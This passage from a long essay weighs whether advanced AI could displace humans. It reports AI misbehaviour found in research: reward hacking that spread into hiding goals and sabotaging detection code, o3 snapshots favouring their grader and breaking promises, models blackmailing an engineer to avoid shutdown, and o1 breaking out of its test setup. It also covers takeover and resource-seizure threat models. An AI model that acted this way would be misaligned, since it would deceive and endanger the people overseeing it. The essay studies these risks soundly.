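The earliest clear experiments used small game-playing agents with no knowledge of human language. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, skilfully avoiding the obstacles. It had learned to get to the right-hand end, because during training that always got it the coin.

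In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training levels had many chests and few keys, so picking up every key was worthwhile. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. This resembles the way humans keep a desire that once reliably led to descendants, even when it no longer does.

Researchers call such failures goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something its makers didn't intend. The experiments show that this can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because the coin did earn the points. They give little evidence of how often it will happen in a model that knows what people mean by "get the coin". Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the error, but choosing that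 fix required knowing that the coin's position was the problem.

### From cheating at code to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a language model that had learned to do this. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

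The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests unrelated to cheating at code. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide them. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, then made it behave well in conversation but not in many tasks where it acted as an agent.

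In some training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Somebody who bluffs at poker doesn't usually become a liar at home, because bluffing is part of the game. Similarly, the effect of the cheating seems to have depended on what it implied about the character who did it. Natural selection has nothing comparable, since a gene spreads or dies out regardless of what anyone thinks an action means.

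The researchers taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so these percentages aren't estimates for commercial models. But the experiment does show that a small flaw in the grading can cause larger, more widespread faults.

### Siding with the grader

A model that pleases its grader is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false information. They wrote thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what different parties wanted from computer code. One copy of a model trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and a second copy trained on documents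 in which these preferences were reversed. If both copies write code that follows the grader's supposed preference, the difference between them comes from what they were told about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues used training documents to teach models what the grader and others wanted, because a model might treat a preference stated in its instructions as a trap. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply imitate an example. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It generally could, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

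They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots favored the grader more strongly when it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The snapshots differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to everybody. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two.

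Quotation marks are harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if its training documents had said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time if they had said that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about twice as high with the documents about finishing tasks in the early snapshot, and 68 times as high in the late one. OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded, so the late snapshot was following the grader against the wishes of the company that made it.

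The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They also showed that it would mostly keep its promises if it had learned that the grader cared.

The usual warning from human evolution is that a trained mind will drift away from the criterion that produced it. The o3 snapshots instead moved towards the criterion as training went on, as if people had become steadily more interested in leaving descendants. The problem was that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted, which is closer to Russell's King Midas example than to people's use of contraception. Both kinds of failure can happen, since the coin-game agent and the model that learned to cheat each acquired tendencies that nobody had rewarded directly.

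A goal of pleasing graders could be hard to manage even though developers control the graders. Højmark and colleagues worry about situations where there is no grader, where the grader is easy to fool, or where the system could take control of the grading. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody could correct it.

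### Which habits does training spread?

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing a model as containing many cognitive patterns that compete to influence what it does next. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. This is a kind of selection, but it happens inside one system, and a pattern doesn't have to survive in the wild to succeed.

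Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

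Varied training gives reward-seeking more chances to grow stronger than any task-specific trick. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to grow stronger. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each such trick has only ten chances, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards still has 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking dominates by the end if the training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

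This result is uncomfortable because variety in training fixed the agent that missed the coin. But doing what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over honest helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only from tasks that the grader scores differently than the developers would.

A habit of pleasing the grader can overtake a habit of doing what the developers intended, even if the two rarely differ. Suppose they differ on 2% of tasks, so that the grader-pleasing habit earns full marks and the intended one earns 98%. If each habit gains influence in proportion to its score, the ratio of the first's influence to the second's grows by a factor of 1/0.98 in every round of training. A grader-pleasing habit that began with a thousandth of the other's influence would draw level after about 342 rounds, or about 687 if they differed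 on only 1% of tasks. To prevent this, somebody would have to catch the grader-pleasing behaviour often enough, and mark it down heavily enough, to cancel its advantage.

Biologists use the same kind of calculation, the replicator equation, to model competing types in a population. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations of a similar form for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It concludes that training can discourage a correct method that is difficult and useful in only one field, because easier and more general methods displace it. Real training is messier than my example, since habits can share weights and help or hinder one another. The mathematics of selection carries over from organisms to training, but training selects for high scores, so it favours survival only if surviving helps with the score.

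### Training that carried over and training that did not

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in invented scenarios where an AI could protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something clearly wrong. Some models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to train this behaviour out of Claude, Anthropic's model, and whether the improvement would hold in different situations.

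They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different material:

| Added training material | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI acts properly | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
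| A larger set of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of correct behaviour had surprisingly little effect when the examples lacked good reasons. Training on conversations in which an AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI in those conversations was in no danger and had no tools to misuse. To produce the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

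Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose training included the imitation dilemmas, misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved, because Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail.

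Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits survived later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. But the researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also say their tests can't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

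This is the best evidence that training can do something evolution could not. Developers can give a model reasons and see it apply them to cases they never mentioned, whereas natural selection could not explain to early humans why descendants mattered. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) offers some further support. It reports that an open model rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved in subjects outside its training and on separate alignment tests. The effect was much weaker on the other models tested, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better training material.

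Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalised in the cases they checked, but nobody can reliably predict which methods will generalise, or how far.

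Models that generalise poorly can still behave well most of the time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned and finds it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person more. Hubinger worries about future systems instead.

### Is the model only continuing a story?

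A model that has read thousands of stories about rebellious machines may write another one when a researcher gives it a similar scenario. On this view, the model resorts to blackmail because that is what usually happens next in such stories, so the blackmail is not evidence of what the model wants.

Boudry takes a similar position. In biology, he argues, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes are more likely to be passed on if the trick works. A language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody after its release, so Boudry thinks it shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. He adds that a model's "goals" are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the lasting drives of animals. Séb Krier of Google,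 whom Boudry quotes, similarly objects to forecasts in which AI capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own".

Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from fiction. In a related test, its misbehaviour rose significantly when they gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude, and reading better stories improved its behaviour. Anthropic has also published a theory, the persona selection model, to help explain why training tends to create human-like AIs. The scenarios were also designed to be dramatic. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

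Other results don't fit the story explanation so well. The agent that ran past the coin wasn't trained on text at all. The o3 snapshots came from a single run of reinforcement learning, which supplied graded tasks rather than new fiction, and later snapshots deferred more to the grader. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to play a character who obeys graders, as a defender of the story explanation could say, but then it created or strengthened that character, and the behaviour doesn't come only from the text the model was first trained on.

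The story explanation also matters less for safety than it may seem, because an agent can have a goal, in the sense relevant here, without having feelings or a stake in the result. If an agent with access to a company's email plays the part of a blackmailer, the engineer still receives the threat. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a similar point in reply to Krier, saying that people at AI companies talk about models' motivations because it helps them predict what the models will do. Several agents have also acted outside their test environments, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents involving Claude to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

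The sceptics have a stronger case on whether a system's goals persist. To remake the world as premise 4 describes, a successor would have to pursue much the same outcome for a long time and in many different settings. None of these experiments shows that. The model that learned to cheat behaved well in conversation but badly as an agent, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a particular kind of situation rather than as a fixed trait. A system whose goals change with its situation would be bad at carrying out a long secret plan, but it would also be hard to certify as safe.

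As Boudry says, a model on its own will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything, but companies increasingly run models as agents that keep notes, check their progress and start the next step without waiting for a person. The software around such an agent can keep returning it to the same task, so it can pursue one outcome for weeks without an animal's lasting drives.

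## Would a far more capable AI take the resources humans need?

If premises 2 and 3 are right, and an AI has far more power than humans and wants different things, it might still leave people alone. Premise 4 depends on whether the AI's plans would use up the land, energy, water and air that people need, and on how much it would lose by leaving them enough.

An AI could attack people because they might stop it. It could ruin their habitat while building something else, as farmers have done to forest monkeys. Or it could outbid them for land and energy without anyone breaking the law. A peace treaty would help prevent an attack, but it wouldn't keep land and energy affordable for people.

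### What AI and people already share

AI already competes with people for electricity. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was about 1.7% of the world total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. The 485 TWh includes data centres that stream films and process bank payments. Consumption by those that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, when all data centres together would use about 950 TWh, or 3% of the world's electricity.

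Data centres take up little land. The 2025 figure works out at an average of 55 gigawatts. Even if each gigawatt needed ten square kilometres of buildings and yards, every data centre in the world would fit into 550 square kilometres, less than the area of Singapore. Solar farms to power them would cover about 5,500 square kilometres if they produced an average of 10 watts per square metre. That is 0.004% of the world's land, whereas crops and pasture cover more than a third.

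None of this threatens anyone's survival, although a large site can raise local electricity prices or strain the water supply in a dry area. The IEA also finds that shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections are making the fastest growth scenarios less likely.

The IEA projects that data centres' electricity consumption will double in about five years. If it kept doubling at that rate, data centres would use as much electricity in about 30 years as the whole world does now, and in little more than a century they would need as much power as Earth receives from sunlight. Growth usually slows when something runs short, so this isn't a forecast. But an AI that could build its own chips, power stations and robots might overcome the shortages that are slowing growth today.

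### Heat and air

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. It radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If machines released the same amount again, for example from nuclear fusion, the average surface temperature would rise by a factor of about 2^(1/4), or 1.19, from 288 to about 342 kelvin (nearly 70°C). Many computer chips already run hotter than that, so the heat would kill people well before it forced the machines to stop.

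Much less heat would still matter. An extra 1% would take about 60 times the energy humanity uses now and would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Additional water vapour in the air would then trap more heat.

Solar panels largely avoid this problem, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But they take up space, so an AI that kept growing on Earth would have to cover more land, add more heat, or both. It would also have no use for breathable air. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, so an AI indifferent to living things might prefer an atmosphere without either.

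### Half a billionth of the Sun

Far more energy is available away from Earth than on it. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, less than half a billionth of the total. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would have no reason to take Earth's share.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that wealth doesn't make anybody generous. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, but he won't send you $77 just because he would never miss it. That $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a vast shell or swarm of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's daylight would lose as much energy as switching off all the collectors for about a hundredth of a second each year. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to accept even that loss. Earth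 might still get infrared radiation from the collectors, but crops can't grow on it.

A reader pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. But he chose the causes, and you were probably not among them. Because the solar system is so large, an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but that doesn't give it a motive to do so.

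Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want so much energy. His simplest answer is that if a company's AI ran off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that training on hard problems rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its o1 model, the computer the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a weakness in the surrounding test system, started a new copy of the missing computer and made it print the secret answer.

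That shows o1 was very persistent at one task, but not that it would seek unlimited resources, since it needed only one answer. The commercial argument is stronger. A hundred AIs might each stop at a few gigawatts, but a single one that kept expanding could still take the sunlight unless somebody stopped it.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

If an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity, even a very slight preference for people might save them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, makes this case in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimates that killing everybody would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers they mostly don't care about, and respecting gods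 they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI would probably have a mixture of preferences too, and Christiano thinks nobody can be confident that none of them would favour the people who built it.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but doubts that this would keep actual humans alive. Just as someone who loves nature might want to redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, an AI fond of people might replace them with a version it liked better. It could also grant their wishes and let them ruin themselves. Christiano answers that if we were trying to help a weaker species and it plainly hated our plan, most of us would try something else.

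An AI's slight preference for keeping people alive would have to compete with its other preferences about the same planet. Suppose it would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive and a millionth to turn Earth into one enormous computer. It would choose the computer even though it cares about humans, because it values the computer a thousand times more.

An AI that could already collect the Sun's entire output would give up only half a billionth of it by leaving people what they need. But an AI whose factories were all on Earth would have to give up more than a third of the land to leave people their fields. An AI would probably go through that Earth-bound stage first, and people would have to survive it to benefit from the AI's later resources.

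### Deliberate attacks and side effects

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he doesn't think the main reason would be that the AI wanted to use their atoms or energy. As Soares recalls, an AI that burned everything alive on a square metre of ground would gain, one time only, about as much energy as ten days of sunlight provide there.

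An AI might have better reasons to attack. While it was still fairly weak, it might kill people to carry out a threat, or because it could not otherwise be sure of winning. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a dangerous rival, and that killing them could be easier than watching them. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, disagrees, arguing that keeping several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If Shulman is right, the most dangerous AI would be one only just strong enough to defeat people.

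Christiano worries more about the side effects of rapid industrialisation than about a Dyson sphere. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, which is less than a ten-billionth of the future of an AI that expects to last a billion years. But a month's delay could decide a war between AIs. If two rivals each double their factories every month and one pauses for a month to protect the climate, it will be half the size of the other when it restarts. Christiano therefore thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover.

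Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the discussion, roughly estimates that if misaligned AI took over, there would be a 40% chance that more than half of all people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would. Nobody has data to support such numbers, but even the people arguing that Yudkowsky is too pessimistic think there is a serious risk of mass death.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) thinks that humans would trade with ants if they could explain the offer to them. The argument responds to a common objection to the hope that AI will trade with humans, which is that humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they would work for $5 and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear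 pipes, look for leaks inside walls or leave the kitchen when asked, and people can't get any of this by force.

AI can talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle. Even somebody with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take an AI less effort than removing them. But Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can.

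Communication doesn't guarantee a bargain either. Riders communicate with horses well enough to work with them, but they don't negotiate the terms of that work with the horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work.

### What comparative advantage can and can't do

Economists respond to the worry that AI will be better at everything by citing comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task, as long as that party's time is limited and has more valuable uses. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon can spend the hours saved on surgery.

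Suppose a person's labour is worth 10 units a day to an AI. The AI could do the work itself, but only by taking machines off other jobs worth 10 units. If it pays the person 6, the person has an income and the AI gains 4. Now suppose the land and energy that keep this person alive would yield 50 units a day if the AI used them instead.

As long as the person owns the land, they can keep selling their labour for 6, or rent the land to the AI for, say, 30 a day and move somewhere cheaper. They can also refuse both offers. The AI's higher productivity makes the land more valuable, so they could end up richer than before.

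If the AI doesn't respect ownership, it can take the land and gain 50 a day. The wage bargain brings it only 4, and even forced, unpaid labour would bring it only 10. If the AI lost 4,600 units in fighting for the land, the extra 46 a day it gained over the wage bargain would make up the loss in 100 days. Comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain by trading, but not that trade is more profitable than theft. In Yudkowsky's historical example, European colonists could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the labour on offer wasn't necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land was.

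Matthew Barnett, a critic of that essay, objects that people would fight very hard to avoid being killed for their atoms, and that an AI would have to take its losses from that fight into account. He is right that the size of these losses matters. If the AI in the example had lost 460,000 units, it would have needed more than 27 years to recover them, and trade might have looked better. But the losses would shrink as the AI grew stronger.

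### Legal rights as a peace treaty

If human safety depends on ownership, making AIs owners too might help. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, though they aren't human either.

They start from the claim that current law gives both sides a reason to strike first. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer who finds that it has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to act quickly. Suppose that peace is worth 5 to each side and war is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 8 and its victim gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1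 instead of 5.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue. They put their hopes in huge numbers of ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a disease. Suppose trade brings each side 2 a year for ten years, as long as peace lasts. Peace is now worth 25 to each side, and a surprise attack is still worth only 8.

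This change doesn't guarantee peace. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, getting 1 instead of 0, so the two sides also need to trust each other. And if the AI becomes so strong that seizing everything is worth 30, it again has a reason to attack. The rights could help it become that strong by letting it earn money and buy more computing power. Salib and Goldstein say the rights are not a panacea, and they also consider imposing legal duties on AIs.

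In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that even very strong AIs might respect human property. He says AIs that own things would come to rely on the property system and wouldn't want to undermine it by robbing humans, since any of them could be next. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* compares this with Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but they don't.

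Alaska is an awkward example because the United States bought it from Russia in 1867 without asking the people who already lived there. Property owners have often protected one another's claims while ignoring those of outsiders. AIs could likewise respect one another's claims and ignore those of humans. Humans would then be safe only if taking human property made the AIs distrust one another.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of its own weights and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It predicts that many separate AIs, based in different countries, would hold one another to the agreement. They might, but if they fought instead, people would face the war between AIs that Christiano fears most. The proposal also needs a rule for who owns what when an AI makes a thousand copies of itself.

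### Partnership in nature

Species with different aims often leave each other alone or even help each other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and rarely attack the young, which would be easy prey. The wolves catch rodents more successfully among the monkeys, and the wolves may keep other predators away. People and bees can harm each other, but farmers need bees to pollinate their crops, and beekeepers look after them. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species mutualism.

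Optimists reason from such cases that AI and humans would probably find a way to live together. They point out that most pairs of species avoid catastrophe, and that greater ability would make it easier for an AI not only to attack people but also to cooperate with them or avoid them.

But most pairs of species hardly meet, so they are weak evidence of what happens when one species wants another's land. Animals that shared land with humans have done much worse than deep-sea worms. Mutualism also lasts only while each side benefits from the other. AI depends on people now, but that dependence would weaken as companies built robots to do people's work.

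Farmers' need for pollination hasn't protected all bees. Beekeepers look after honeybees, but many wild bees have lost their habitat to the same farms that need pollinators. An AI might likewise look after a few people with rare skills and neglect the rest.

### Would AI leave for space?

The chemist Ugo Bardi expects AIs and humans to compete for land at first and live in peace later. *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with Claude's help, starts from competitive exclusion, as in the earlier example of the two grazing species. AIs would want land for solar panels and people want it for food, so humans "risk being paneled out". But trees and grass compete for sunlight too, and grass survives above the treeline, where trees can't grow. Bardi thinks a similar boundary could separate AIs from humans. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live, and he estimates that 30 to 40% of the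 ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

Space would attract AIs even more. A solar panel above Earth's atmosphere receives 1,360 watts per square metre without nights or clouds, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi acknowledges that computers in space have trouble shedding heat and that radiation damages them. AIs there would also need minerals, but the Moon, Mars and the asteroids might supply many of them.

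In his peaceful future, AIs would mine whatever minerals remained on Earth, and a smaller human population would get by with recycled metal and perhaps a simpler, agricultural way of life.

AIs that moved to space might still compete with humans for resources. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that computers need mass and energy. The largest supply for an AI that left Earth would therefore be the Sun, which people need to survive. Bardi's boundary protects humans only if AIs stop well short of using all of it, and he ends by trusting that superior minds will be merciful.

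### Losing control at market prices

People could also lose the resources they need without any attack or theft. Ownership protected the person in the example whose land would yield 50 units a day, but many people don't own the land they live on. A tenant who earned 6 a day couldn't outbid an AI that could pay up to 50 for the same land and energy, and would have nowhere to live even if all the contracts were fair and the courts honest.

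*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could lead to this kind of outcome without any AI planning to take power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and they spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even harsh rulers a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

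People might not notice at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60% of them, or 60 units. The economy then grows to 2,000 units, but people's share falls to 6%, so they receive 120. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if AIs have bid up the price of land tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence in a growing economy "relative disempowerment". They use "absolute disempowerment" for the point at which people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps while still having plenty of cheap entertainment.

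Better alignment of individual AIs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Even if each company's AI followed its owner's instructions, each owner might replace workers because competitors were doing the same. Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, or reserve land for people, but the companies would have more and more money to lobby against such laws.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats society as almost passive. The account includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the feedback that could slow or reverse the damage. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects fear of AI to produce mass movements and serious conflict, possibly before AI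 becomes powerful enough to displace people.

The IEA reports that communities are already opposing data centres and that public acceptance is becoming a constraint on building them. This is some evidence against the idea that people would lose power gradually without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that the usual means of resistance would weaken as AI spread. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government that depends on its soldiers can't easily order them to fire on their own families. People would have a much better chance of protecting their share of land and energy while the economy still needed their work.

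## Is an AI successor with other goals worse than human descendants with other goals?

According to the second species argument, a successor with different goals would be dangerous. But future humans will also have different goals than people alive today, and probably much more power. The economist Robin Hanson therefore thinks that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. If he is right, premise 3 could be true without giving anyone a special reason to worry about machines.

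Whether a change of goals is bad depends on who loses what. A successor could cause people to lose their lives, their control over what happens next, or the things they value, such as friendship, music and conscious experience. These losses can happen separately. A conqueror may take control of a country while killing few of its people. A language may die out because its speakers' children prefer another one, even though nobody has attacked them or taken away their vote.

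### Hanson's challenge

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, assumes that human cultures can differ enormously, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, someone who lived for 20 years after retiring would see as much cultural change as now takes 1,000 years. The young might find the old as strange as we find people of the eleventh century, and the young would have most of the power.

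Successors with different goals could remake the world without any AI. Hanson compares this with a single AI suddenly improving itself and conquering the world, and finds three main differences. The AI would be made of metal instead of flesh, which he doubts is important. Change would come faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it had overtaken. He concedes that even with human successors, a peaceful retirement for the people they overtake is "far from assured".

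Hanson's later essay *AI is Acceleration* argues that history follows the same pattern. Descendants became more capable than their living ancestors and won most conflicts with them, and the descendants' values changed even when the ancestors disapproved. The ancestors still made great sacrifices for their descendants. Stopping this pattern now would require "unprecedented powers over descendants".

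Hanson counts AIs as literal descendants. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a descendant as any later thing that someone causes to resemble them and that tends to produce more things like itself. By this definition, a novelist whose book inspires similar books has descendants, and so do the people whose writing trains AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that natural selection favours being wary of existing rivals but indulgent towards descendants, however strange. He compares people who fear AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because space colonists might one day outnumber those who stayed. Those colonists don't exist yet, and would be descendants of people on Earth.

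Natural selection is a poor guide to what people should do, though, and anyone who uses contraception already disregards what it favours. Readers of Hanson's essay also objected that people love particular children and feel attached to humanity, and that defining "descendant" more broadly doesn't make them feel the same way about software.

The comparison with space is also weak because many people alive now may have to live alongside very capable AIs. People on Earth could reasonably oppose a colony if they expected the colonists to return in ten years and take their houses. Hanson's own criteria allow for this objection. He thinks descendants most deserve support if they inherit many of our features, need our help, are likely to spread widely and do the least harm to other descendants. An AI that killed everyone's children would do very badly on the last criterion, however much human culture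 it had absorbed.

### What would human descendants keep?

Hanson has debated several people who expect human descendants to stay more like us than AIs would. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two of these conversations. In one, Katja Grace suggests that people's methods change while their basic wants, such as enjoying their experiences, stay much the same. Hanson replies that people can't reliably tell which of their wants are basic. For example, someone may not know whether they want friends in order to find sexual partners or want sexual partners in order to impress their friends. He also thinks that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

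The other debater, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, would be mostly content with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. He expects that an ancient Greek who visited the present would get over the shock and approve of much of it. Hanson replies that many things would appal the visitor, including our neglect of the old gods, our disrespect for elders and our promiscuity.

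Culture has changed religion and marriage enormously but has hardly changed the wants that humans share with other apes, so both sides have a point. Hanson expects AIs to acquire many human values through training, because companies want products that fit into human roles and behave as if they share those values.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained for the human economy will have values like ours. Somebody can do a job well for reasons that would alarm their employer, and OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with its grader during training. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson assumes that laws would still protect people once AIs had most of the physical power.

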